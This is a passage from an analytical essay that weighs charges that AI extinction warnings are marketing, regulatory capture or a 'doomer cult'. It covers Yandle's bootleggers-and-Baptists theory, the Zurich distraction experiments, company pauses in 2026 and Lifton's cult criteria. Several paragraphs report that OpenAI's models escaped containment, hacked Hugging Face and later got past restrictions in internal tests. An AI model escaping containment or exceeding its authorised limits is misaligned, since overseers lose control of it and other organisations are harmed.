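Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described in Undark in 2023 how extinction warnings can work as marketing. He knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincerely worried, but he also thought that telling people AI could end human existence was "a pretty effective way" to tell them that AI research is important. This can work even on people who don't believe the warnings. A manager who hears that AI is that powerful may worry mainly that competitors will adopt it first. Governments may have the same worry about China and decide to invest more and regulate less.

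Calo also said that companies would have to spend a lot of money to reduce bias, surveillance, job losses or energy use, and that investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off privacy, security and ethics staff. He predicted that action against extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to university laboratories, which would cost very little by comparison.

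That second argument is a version of the distraction hypothesis. Emily Bender says extinction talk hides "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation". The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) quoted her list in *Existential Risk?* and added that regulators who spend time on preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power has publicly considered allowing, have less time for data privacy, transparency and antitrust, where new rules might reduce technology companies' profits. The editors of *Nature* took a similar line that June. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to them, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive.

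In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that companies might find extinction a comfortable subject. Profits continue if advanced AI stays under control, and no longer matter if it doesn't and everyone dies. Either way, the risk never appears in the accounts as a cost, whereas a rule against discriminatory software would. They accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but think this can't happen while longtermists rely on their calculation about future lives, because no present harm can outweigh the result.

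Their account of the company's incentives omits accidents that fall far short of extinction, after which the company can still be sued and lose customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has since faced a lawsuit and an investigative subpoena from California's attorney general over the incident, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. So a company that warns about losing control of AI draws attention to a risk that can soon cost it money.

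On the day of the 2023 statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from the people who control it and use it to gain power and wealth. They said the company heads who had signed the statement were in the best position to do that, and that the regulations those company heads were proposing would strengthen their position. They warned against trusting anyone who wants to sell a dangerous technology and also be in charge of protecting people from it.

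They also argued that if the signatories sincerely believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company heads should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. Researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. Since the signatories weren't doing this, Lazar and colleagues concluded that most of them thought runaway AI was still some way off, in which case more urgent harms should come first.

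The test is useful for judging an executive who claims the danger is immediate but carries on anyway. It is less useful for judging someone who thinks the danger is a few years away, or that shutting down one company would only let another take the lead. The second belief is convenient for executives but could still be true.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle developed an account of capture in which nobody has to lie. He had assumed that regulators made costly rules by mistake and would stop if they learned some economics. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed rules. Many of the regulators he met already knew quite a lot of economics, and some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the costly rules.

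Yandle illustrated this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they had no legal competition on Sundays. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) made the theory more precise, and so easier to test, than the claim that different people can want the same law. He argued that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough by itself. He also argued that the details of a rule show who benefits. For example, bootleggers supported a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but would never have supported a ban on drinking it.

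He looked in modern regulations for stricter limits on new plants than on old ones, exemptions for existing businesses, and rules that require a particular technology instead of a result. The Clean Air Act of 1977 made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned cleaner coal. Groups tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States celebrated, as did most environmental groups, while miners of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage.

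When the analogy is applied to AI, the Baptists are people like Hinton and the staff of campaigning nonprofits, and the bootleggers are companies that hope to profit from the rules these people want. Bootleggers usually stay out of sight, but Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement themselves. Yandle had already seen bootleggers come into the open in the climate politics of the 1990s, when they began to appear "in Baptist costumes". American corn growers, for example, defended an ethanol subsidy by citing global warming.

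A group's interest in a climate subsidy is a reason to examine the subsidy, but it has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. Similarly, a critic who shows that an AI company would profit from a rule has found a good reason to distrust the rule, but this does not change the probability of extinction.

### Whether readers forget present harms

If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about present harms than people who haven't. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments, each with different participants, 10,800 in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

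The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened, although only the third experiment included all three ratings.

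The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table gives Hoes and Gilardi's estimates of how the headlines changed the same group's ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least that large by chance if the headlines made no difference. The researchers adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would have looked significant by luck.

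| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
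| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, these effects should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance and did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. The only clearly significant effect is positive and comes from the first experiment, where reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms as well.

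This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, though the article's title is a little too confident. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments have two relevant limits. By February 2024 people had been hearing about AI and extinction for most of a year, so even the control group had probably come across the idea, and the researchers were measuring the effect of five more headlines. Participants could also rate every danger highly, so the ratings don't show what happens when someone has to choose between dangers, as legislators do when they decide which bills get a hearing.

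Other research suggests that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages that groups seeking stronger AI governance could use, with a sample of 1,063 people. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. Many people avoid thinking about their own deaths, and extinction gives them nothing to connect with their own lives.

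That was before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought extinction wide news coverage. The pollster David Shor then found that AI had gained as much importance to American voters in a week as in the previous year, according to figures that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced. Mowshowitz doubted that opinion had shifted as much as the polls suggested. Voters were still thinking about jobs, however. Eighty percent thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64 percent thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

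### Whether legislators and funders do

Critics such as Ng worried more about regulators than about newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, draws the same distinction. The Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it doesn't show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

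Loi and colleagues offer some evidence of influence on institutions. They report that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, has spent $336 million on AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to lawmakers. To show that this access distracted the senators from present harms, one would also need to know what work on those harms they would otherwise have done.

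In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tried to turn the critics' claims into a proper argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. These effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

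They found most of the links unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than extinction warnings do. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if extinction warnings had distracted him from other harms.

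Swoboda and colleagues also observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison is less convincing, because a tobacco company gains nothing by calling its cigarettes especially deadly. As Calo argues, an AI company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it as powerful.

They relied partly on an analysis of Google searches before, during and after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. Search interest in most critics of AI's present harms, and in their organisations, held steady or grew. In a statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with fewer about copyright, but also with more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Funders also kept supporting the field. In August 2023 the Ford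 Foundation awarded $1.33 million to the League and $1.1 million to DAIR.

The data are now mainly of historical interest. Their author, who worked in AI governance and sided more with people worried about extinction, called each strand of evidence weak. Interest in AI was growing fast in 2023, so attention to present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the extinction warnings. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. That is a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but anyone can look up their examples.

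Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may help with present harms but do little about extinction, so a regulator with limited staff would have to choose. Nobody seems to have measured how often regulators face such choices or what they give up.

Technology executives have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and that much talk of AI's future abilities was speculative. Anyone who dismisses extinction warnings solely because the people making them have a commercial interest would have to dismiss Clegg's objection for the same reason.

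### What companies did in 2026

A company that used extinction warnings as advertising would want its employees to repeat them, and would avoid taking expensive steps to reduce the danger. In 2026 there was evidence on both points.

The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of leading AI laboratories about the risks of superintelligence, and had published 12 of them when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, most people in such interviews are usually former employees because laboratories discourage current ones from speaking, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. He thinks this refutes both the marketing and the capture charges, since companies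 that wanted to spread the warnings would not censor them.

Google DeepMind has agreements that forbid staff to disparage the company, according to a Washington Post report that Wilkins (2026) relayed in November in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Many staff had signed as a condition of employment. Dozens of them joined a discussion of the clause, and one told the Post that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if no court would enforce it.

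This evidence is weaker than Mowshowitz suggests. A non-disparagement clause covers every kind of criticism, including complaints about bias or working conditions. And a company might like its chief executive to say that AI is dangerously powerful, which makes its product sound impressive, but dislike an engineer saying that the company is being reckless with it, which could lead to an investigation. Employees have not been completely silent either. Minutes after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he and others there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reported. He put the risk at over 10 percent within a decade.

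It is also unclear who would find that figure attractive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a plane or a drug. Calo's mechanism could still work on investors and anxious managers, but the same warning is more likely to hurt the company with voters and regulators.

Pauses are better evidence because they cost money. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after further incidents in which its agents got past restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October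 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI paused alone, so the delays gave its rivals time to catch up, and withholding a product is a poor way to advertise it. This is hard to reconcile with Rushkoff's view that the companies were bluffing. The incidents also undermine Calo's 2023 claim that there was no obvious path from existing models to an AI that could evade containment, although breaking out of a test is still far from ending humanity.

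Still, the pauses don't prove that OpenAI's leaders fear extinction. Each followed a breach or a failed test, and a company facing lawsuits would have good reason to stop and repair its security whatever it believed about extinction. OpenAI also fell far short of the standard that Lazar and colleagues had set, since it did not shut down its data centres or hand them to a government.

The commercial record supports the critics more. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year. Years of warnings have not ruined business, but one would also expect that if customers simply found the products useful. Showing that the warnings helped would require comparing similar companies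 that did and did not issue them, or asking buyers what had persuaded them.

### Rules that burden rivals

According to Yandle's theory, self-interested companies should support moral appeals freely but be selective about rules. AI executives behaved roughly this way in 2023. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing specific. They did not sign the pause letter, and a pause would have let slower competitors catch up. Musk, their would-be competitor, did sign it. Calo noted that Altman also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the European Union's rules became too burdensome.

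This fits the capture charge well, but executives might also have believed in the danger and thought a six-month pause was a bad remedy. The critics' evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The proposals of September 2026 are harder to interpret. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed within days, and Hassabis joined them. The Irish Times reported that Altman had already told employees that OpenAI would slow down alongside rival laboratories.

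A company that offers to slow down only if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others accept, and it may even profit if they do. One of Yandle's examples is the protection of the northern spotted owl, which put millions of acres of federal forest off limits to loggers in the early 1990s. Lumber prices rose, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had plenty of its own land, earned 81 percent more in one quarter than a year earlier. Leading AI companies that agreed to slow down together could likewise save on training costs and keep selling their existing models. The companies feared that such an agreement would raise antitrust concerns.

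One weakness of the owl example is that Chinese start-ups with competitive models would be outside the agreement and could take the customers. But one part of Amodei's proposal did not depend on anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to admitting outside evaluators, and that Altman had promised to match this. Evaluators with real access could publish findings that embarrass the company, so this commitment is more informative than the essay, though how much more depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and disclose.

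Companies have also supported two California bills on the independent assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Here too the two kinds of supporter could want the same thing, since campaigners have asked for outside checks for years and a large company can pay for them more easily than a start-up. Yandle's method would be to ignore the speeches and look for particular clauses. The leading companies have a commercial reason to support a rule if every developer pays about the same for an assessment, or if an approved company gains protection from lawsuits, but the rule falls mainly on them if the cost rises with the size and power of a model. David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture needs this kind of evidence as well.

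Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, when any of them could stop by itself, according to Smartmania. His argument is close to the sincerity test of 2023, but he thinks the danger is real and puts the chance of human extinction at about one in two.

### People with nothing to sell

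All three mechanisms apply best to executives. A university professor has no AI product to advertise, no present harms to hide and no rivals to burden with regulation. Hinton left Google before he began to speak freely. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, many people from universities, politics and charities also signed the extinction statement. These signatories don't share the executives' possible self-interest.

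Critics can answer that academics have other interests in warning of extinction. Calo thought such warnings raised the status of "the people closest to AI", and he expected donations to flow to university laboratories willing to use the language of longtermism. These incentives may sway some researchers, but apparently not most, since only 3 percent named extinction as their greatest worry in the survey described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

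Employees of AI companies are an intermediate case. They have a financial interest in the industry through their salaries and often shares, but many of their warnings are about their own employer. When Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The Irish Times reported that some staff were urging executives to pause development, which would delay the share sales that could make those employees rich. In Palisade's interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. The interviews can't show how common such views are, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented.

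Critics can still say that professors and campaigners help the industry without knowing it, which is how Yandle described the Baptists, and they may be right. An honest warning from Bengio could make a company's product sound more impressive, or help pass a law that the company's lawyers drafted. But critics who say this have given up the claim that Bengio is insincere, and have offered no reason to think he is wrong. Their point is better understood as advice to campaigners to read the clauses of any bill that AI companies also support.

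## The charge that AI risk experts belong to a doomer cult

A week after the extinction statement of 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He accepted that many of the people warning of extinction were sincere "Baptists": "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". Some of them had helped invent the technology, and he thought their fear of it was absurd. He explained their fear by claiming that they had fallen in with a cult.

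### From Andreessen to Sankar

Andreessen began with the technical argument that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He argued that it has no goals because it is not alive, and called the idea that it will decide to kill people a category error. He then complained that nobody on the other side could say what would prove them wrong, and that some of them wanted air strikes on data centres. He wrote that such an unscientific and extreme position entitled him to question its holders' motives.

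He suspected some AI builders of boasting, since confessing guilt over an invention is a way of claiming credit for it. He thought others were "paid to be doomers". He described the rest as a cult, one of many in California that ranged from the harmless to the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family, and noted that Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of its donors.

*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an early report on effective altruists in Washington, mentioned observers who thought the movement had become a cult obsessed with doomsday. In May 2026 the New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* accused the movement of embedding its followers in newsrooms, and accused the columnist Ezra Klein of soliciting donations for "the cult". Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that nearly every sentence of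 the article was wrong. Even an accurate list of 80 sympathetic journalists would not show that anyone had placed them in their jobs.

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Shyam Sankar of Palantir published the essay *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* in The Free Press, an American online publication. Sankar (2026) argued that effective altruists rank all needs by one calculation, and so give no special weight to their own country, their own species or people alive today. He described a network of overlapping institutions and fortunes whose aim is to restrict Americans' access to AI. He called the "EA doomsayers" the Leninist vanguard of "the algorithmic age", a reference to Lenin's idea of a small group with special insight into the future and a special right to make others comply.

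Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes Sankar on Fox News calling effective altruism "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" and saying its prophecies have no basis in technical reality. He contrasted people who want to create a "machine god" with people who want to use AI for jobs and prosperity.

The day after that broadcast, Maréchal (2026), a critic with very different politics, used the same word for a much larger group. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* describes a "cult of AI" whose believers expect all-knowing machines to solve every human problem and therefore feel obliged to build them as fast as possible. Elon Musk is her main example. A day later, Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called effective altruism "a dangerous cult",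 as they had in a December 2025 article.

Nathalie Maréchal and Sankar both say that a cult runs the leading AI laboratories and wants to take power from everyone else. The Free Press Journal used the words "Attempted Coup" in its headline about Sankar's essay, and Maréchal borrowed the phrase "coup from above" from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. But Sankar objects to people who want to slow AI down, while Maréchal mainly objects to people speeding it up.

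### What "cult" can mean

People who use the word have at least three accusations in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning of "cult" | Evidence that would support it | People it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| A belief structured like religious prophecy | Believers keep the forecast whatever happens and can name nothing that would change their minds | Anyone with a forecast, whatever groups they belong to |
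| A group that controls its members | Leaders isolate members, punish doubt or make it costly to leave | Members of one particular group |
| A small elite that claims the right to decide for everyone | Its members seek power that voters, courts and legislatures cannot check | People with money, office or a company |

Critics often switch between meanings of "cult" without saying so. Andreessen's examples of Californian cults were notorious for what they did to their members and victims, but his evidence against AI risk experts was about the structure of their beliefs. A person's forecast doesn't show that a guru controls them, and the forecast may be accurate even if one does.

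### Belief in the shape of prophecy

Andreessen's main evidence was Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, into which he inserted AI terms in square brackets. It describes people who believe that a great transformation is coming, that only dramatic events can change its course, that a group of the devout will bring it about or survive it, and that believers will then be rewarded in a purified world. Andreessen thought the resemblance was obvious and was surprised that more people did not see it.

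The first element fits, since many AI risk experts do expect AI to transform society completely. But Andreessen expects this too, so if expecting a technological transformation makes someone a millenarian, both sides qualify. He wrote that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created, that developing it is a moral obligation, and that every child will have a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". Four months later he published a manifesto, and a line Fortune (2023) quoted from it begins "We believe", like a creed. According to Techdirt, effective accelerationists treat scepticism as "dangerous heresy".

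The part about rewards fits much less well, because in the scenario that Hinton or Yudkowsky fears, the believers die along with everyone else. Andreessen addressed this by adding to the definition that they would at least be "acknowledged to have been correct all along", which is a small reward compared with heaven. The definition better fits people who look forward to AGI. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the themes of paradise and deliverance from the body in futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, and Torres, quoted by Brennan, has called the TESCREAL outlook "a new, secular religion".

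The part about dramatic events fits Yudkowsky, who proposed strikes on data centres, but most proposals, including the pause letter's, are much less dramatic. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs objects that Yudkowsky is about as extreme as critics of AI get and can't represent the rest. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks that shouting "you're in a cult" doesn't answer Andreessen's own question of whether it will.

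A belief can resemble a myth and still be true. Andreessen traced the fear of AI to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, but he granted that such myths exist to make people take new dangers seriously, since fire can burn down a city. The resemblance is a reason to look for wishful or fearful thinking, but one still has to look at the evidence about AI.

### Whether anything could prove the warnings wrong

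Andreessen's best question was "What would falsify the hypothesis?" If no event could count against a forecast of extinction, the people who make it hold it on faith.

Nobody can test the whole forecast, because a survivor can always say that the disaster is still to come and a disaster would leave no one to record the result. Forecasts of nuclear war have the same defect. But the warning rests on a chain of more ordinary claims:

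1. Companies will build AI systems that are more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Some of those systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and will get around attempts to stop them.
3. Developers will not learn to prevent this in time.
4. A system that escapes control could kill everyone, or nearly everyone.

The first claim would look less plausible if progress stalled for years, the second if more capable models also became more reliably obedient, and the third if researchers found a dependable way to detect hidden aims. Evidence of this kind from his own research made Bengio more optimistic in January 2026.

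On the first two claims, events have supported the people Andreessen mocked more than they have supported him. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), a leading article from The Economist that the Hindustan Times reprinted, calls effective altruists' repeated success in predicting the rapid progress of AI "impressive". It adds that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that appeared on effective altruist blogs years ago. Andreessen wrote that people control AI, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when OpenAI had not wanted them to. He also wrote that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, but those agents were harmful without being alive, whether or not they "wanted" anything in the sense that an animal does.

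This record deserves some caution because bloggers have published so many frightening scenarios that a reader who searches them afterwards will find some that match what happened. A fairer test would take dated predictions and count both hits and misses. Success on the first two claims also doesn't prove the fourth, which matters most and has the least evidence.

Some defenders also state their case in a form that is hard to refute. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that "doomers" treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into omniscience, when any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others and has to learn about the world by observation. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known rationalist blogger, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent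 still, and that "at some point" they will overtake people. He also accused Pinker of having doubted each new round of progress since 2019. He is persuasive about Pinker's record, but "at some point" has no date, so no slowdown could refute the prediction. Forecasters who say what year this will happen, or what task AI will have mastered by a given year, meet Andreessen's challenge better.

In a related argument, Sankar says the cult has prophesied doom since the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing", and takes this as a sign that the belief never came from evidence. AI had been a research field for about fifty years by then, although it had nothing like today's language models. He is right that the earliest warnings came from reasoning about hypothetical machines, since there were no real ones to test. Those warnings are therefore weak evidence about today's models, but that is no reason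 to discount researchers who have since tested real systems, or Hinton, whose alarm dates only from 2023.

### Groups that control their members

Psychologists and former members have drawn up many lists of the signs of a coercive group. One of the most widely used is the list of eight features in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed forty people who had gone through "thought reform" in Communist China. The table compares these features with the effective altruist and rationalist movements as a whole.

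| Lifton's feature | What the group does | The wider movements |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Controls what members read and whom they talk to | Weak: members argue on public forums, though some share both a house and an employer |
| Mystical manipulation | Stages experiences so that they seem spontaneous or destined | No obvious parallel |
| Demand for purity | Divides the world into pure and impure and makes members feel guilty | Partial: high standards of giving and work wear some people out |
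| Confession | Makes members reveal private faults to the group | Not general, but reported in at least one offshoot |
| Sacred science | Puts its central doctrine beyond question | Weak: about 30 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey did not rate AI risk a top or near-top priority |
| Loaded language | Replaces thought with stock phrases | Partial: plenty of jargon, as in most technical fields |
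| Doctrine over person | Tells members to distrust their own experience when it conflicts with doctrine | Partial: a taste for conclusions that offend ordinary moral feeling |
| Dispensing of existence | Treats outsiders as having no right to live | The reverse: members try to count distant strangers' lives equally |

The cult charge fits the movements as a whole poorly. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a hostile account from a partisan newsletter, calls the movement "a secular cult" that often reaches people as undergraduates. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes such recruits at the University of Pennsylvania, with cheap pizza, students talking about their careers and a club president struggling with his slides.

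The case for control is stronger where members live and work together. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* sets accounts of members who slowly lost their spark beside the privileges of leaders, including a £15 million manor house near Oxford, enough by its estimate to save 3,458 people from malaria. It also cites TIME's 2023 report of sexual harassment and abuse in a group house, and concludes that it is hard to take in all these stories and not think "cult". The abuse is serious whatever one calls it, but it is evidence of a coercive movement only if there are also signs that the movement's institutions protected the abusers or punished the people who complained, which has to be shown case by case.

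Some small groups around the rationalist community fit Lifton's list much better. Andreessen's cult passage links to a LessWrong post about its writer's time at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. The writer was responding to an account by Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research. The philosopher Geoff Anders had founded Leverage in 2011 to improve the world using a psychological theory he had devised. Curzi described colleagues who lived together and went through long sessions of psychological "debugging" with people who had power over their careers. She said some came to fear that others were infecting them with demons. These accounts resemble the confession and controlled surroundings on Lifton's list. Other former staff remember the place more kindly, and the original group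 broke up in 2019.

The Zizians are the worst case. They gathered around a blogger known as Ziz, who had attended workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality and then turned against it. In 2019 police arrested Ziz and three companions at a protest outside one of the Center's retreats. Members combined radical veganism with an elaborate theory of the two halves of the brain. In January 2025 a gunfight in Vermont between two of their associates and US border agents killed one of the associates and an agent, David Maland. *The Tech Boys' New Religions*, from the partisan newsletter Malone News, connects the group with six deaths in three states, and its account of these events agrees with mainstream reporting. It presents the Zizians as what happens when "rationalism becomes a cult". But rationalists had publicly warned about them years before the shooting, and the Zizians regarded the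 community's institutions as enemies.

Critics can fairly ask why one community has produced several such groups. Ozy Brennan, a member of that community, addresses the question in the Asterisk essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan starts with Yudkowsky's writings, which promise that people can learn to think far better than others do and then help save the world. That promise attracts some young people who are lonely, ambitious and looking for a teacher. Brennan argues that groups went wrong when members cut themselves off from outside friends and jobs and spent their days analysing one another's minds instead of doing work whose results could have shown them their mistakes. Believing that the fate of the world was at stake also made it easier for them to excuse almost anything.

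Brennan's explanation partly concedes the charge. Fear of an AI catastrophe can contribute to a group becoming abusive, because enormous stakes make ordinary limits look petty. The fear is not enough by itself, since most people who share it keep their jobs and friends. Other causes have also produced abusive groups in much the same way, including small revolutionary parties and strict churches. The explanation does not apply to Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who spent decades in universities and never lived in a rationalist group house.

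Anthropic is harder to place because it is a large company with an unusual culture. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* reported in February 2026 that people close to the company described a "cult-like atmosphere" and professed faith in Dario Amodei, who addresses the staff twice a month in what they call Dario Vision Quest. Báo Mới's *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of a Washington Post investigation, adds that even applicants for administrative jobs have a culture interview. One had to read Amodei's essays beforehand. After rejecting an applicant, a recruiter reportedly said the interview tested whether people were ready to join the "cult". The company also investigated a leak of Amodei's views on Middle Eastern funding and dismissed the employee it held responsible.

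Selecting staff who agree with the boss produces consensus whether or not the boss is right, so a consensus inside Anthropic deserves less weight than the number of employees suggests. Control in Lifton's sense would require more than this kind of selection. Amodei encourages discussion at his meetings, according to the same summary, and many companies dismiss people who leak. Coxon left and went on a media tour to attack his former employer, and Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning and kept his job.

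Other researchers left Google DeepMind at about the same time. The Free Press Journal reports that Bilal Chughtai resigned because he feared humanity was running out of time, and that Josh Engels had moved to METR three weeks earlier. These departures show that people can leave the companies, but not that they can easily abandon the belief, since all of these researchers still held it. Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of the movement's fiercest critics, is better evidence that people can abandon it.

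Defenders also point out that effective altruism has no leader. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that this is a good thing, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Khaleej Times also quotes Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian nonprofit and calls effective altruism "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Without a leader, nobody can issue orders to the whole movement, but small groups inside it can still acquire gurus, and nobody has the authority to close those groups down.

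### Who gets to decide

Sankar compares AI risk experts with Lenin, whose vanguard claimed both to understand the future better than other people and to have the right to force them to comply. AI risk experts do claim to understand the future better, as do epidemiologists and central bankers. Whether AI risk experts also claim a right to force compliance depends on what they have proposed.

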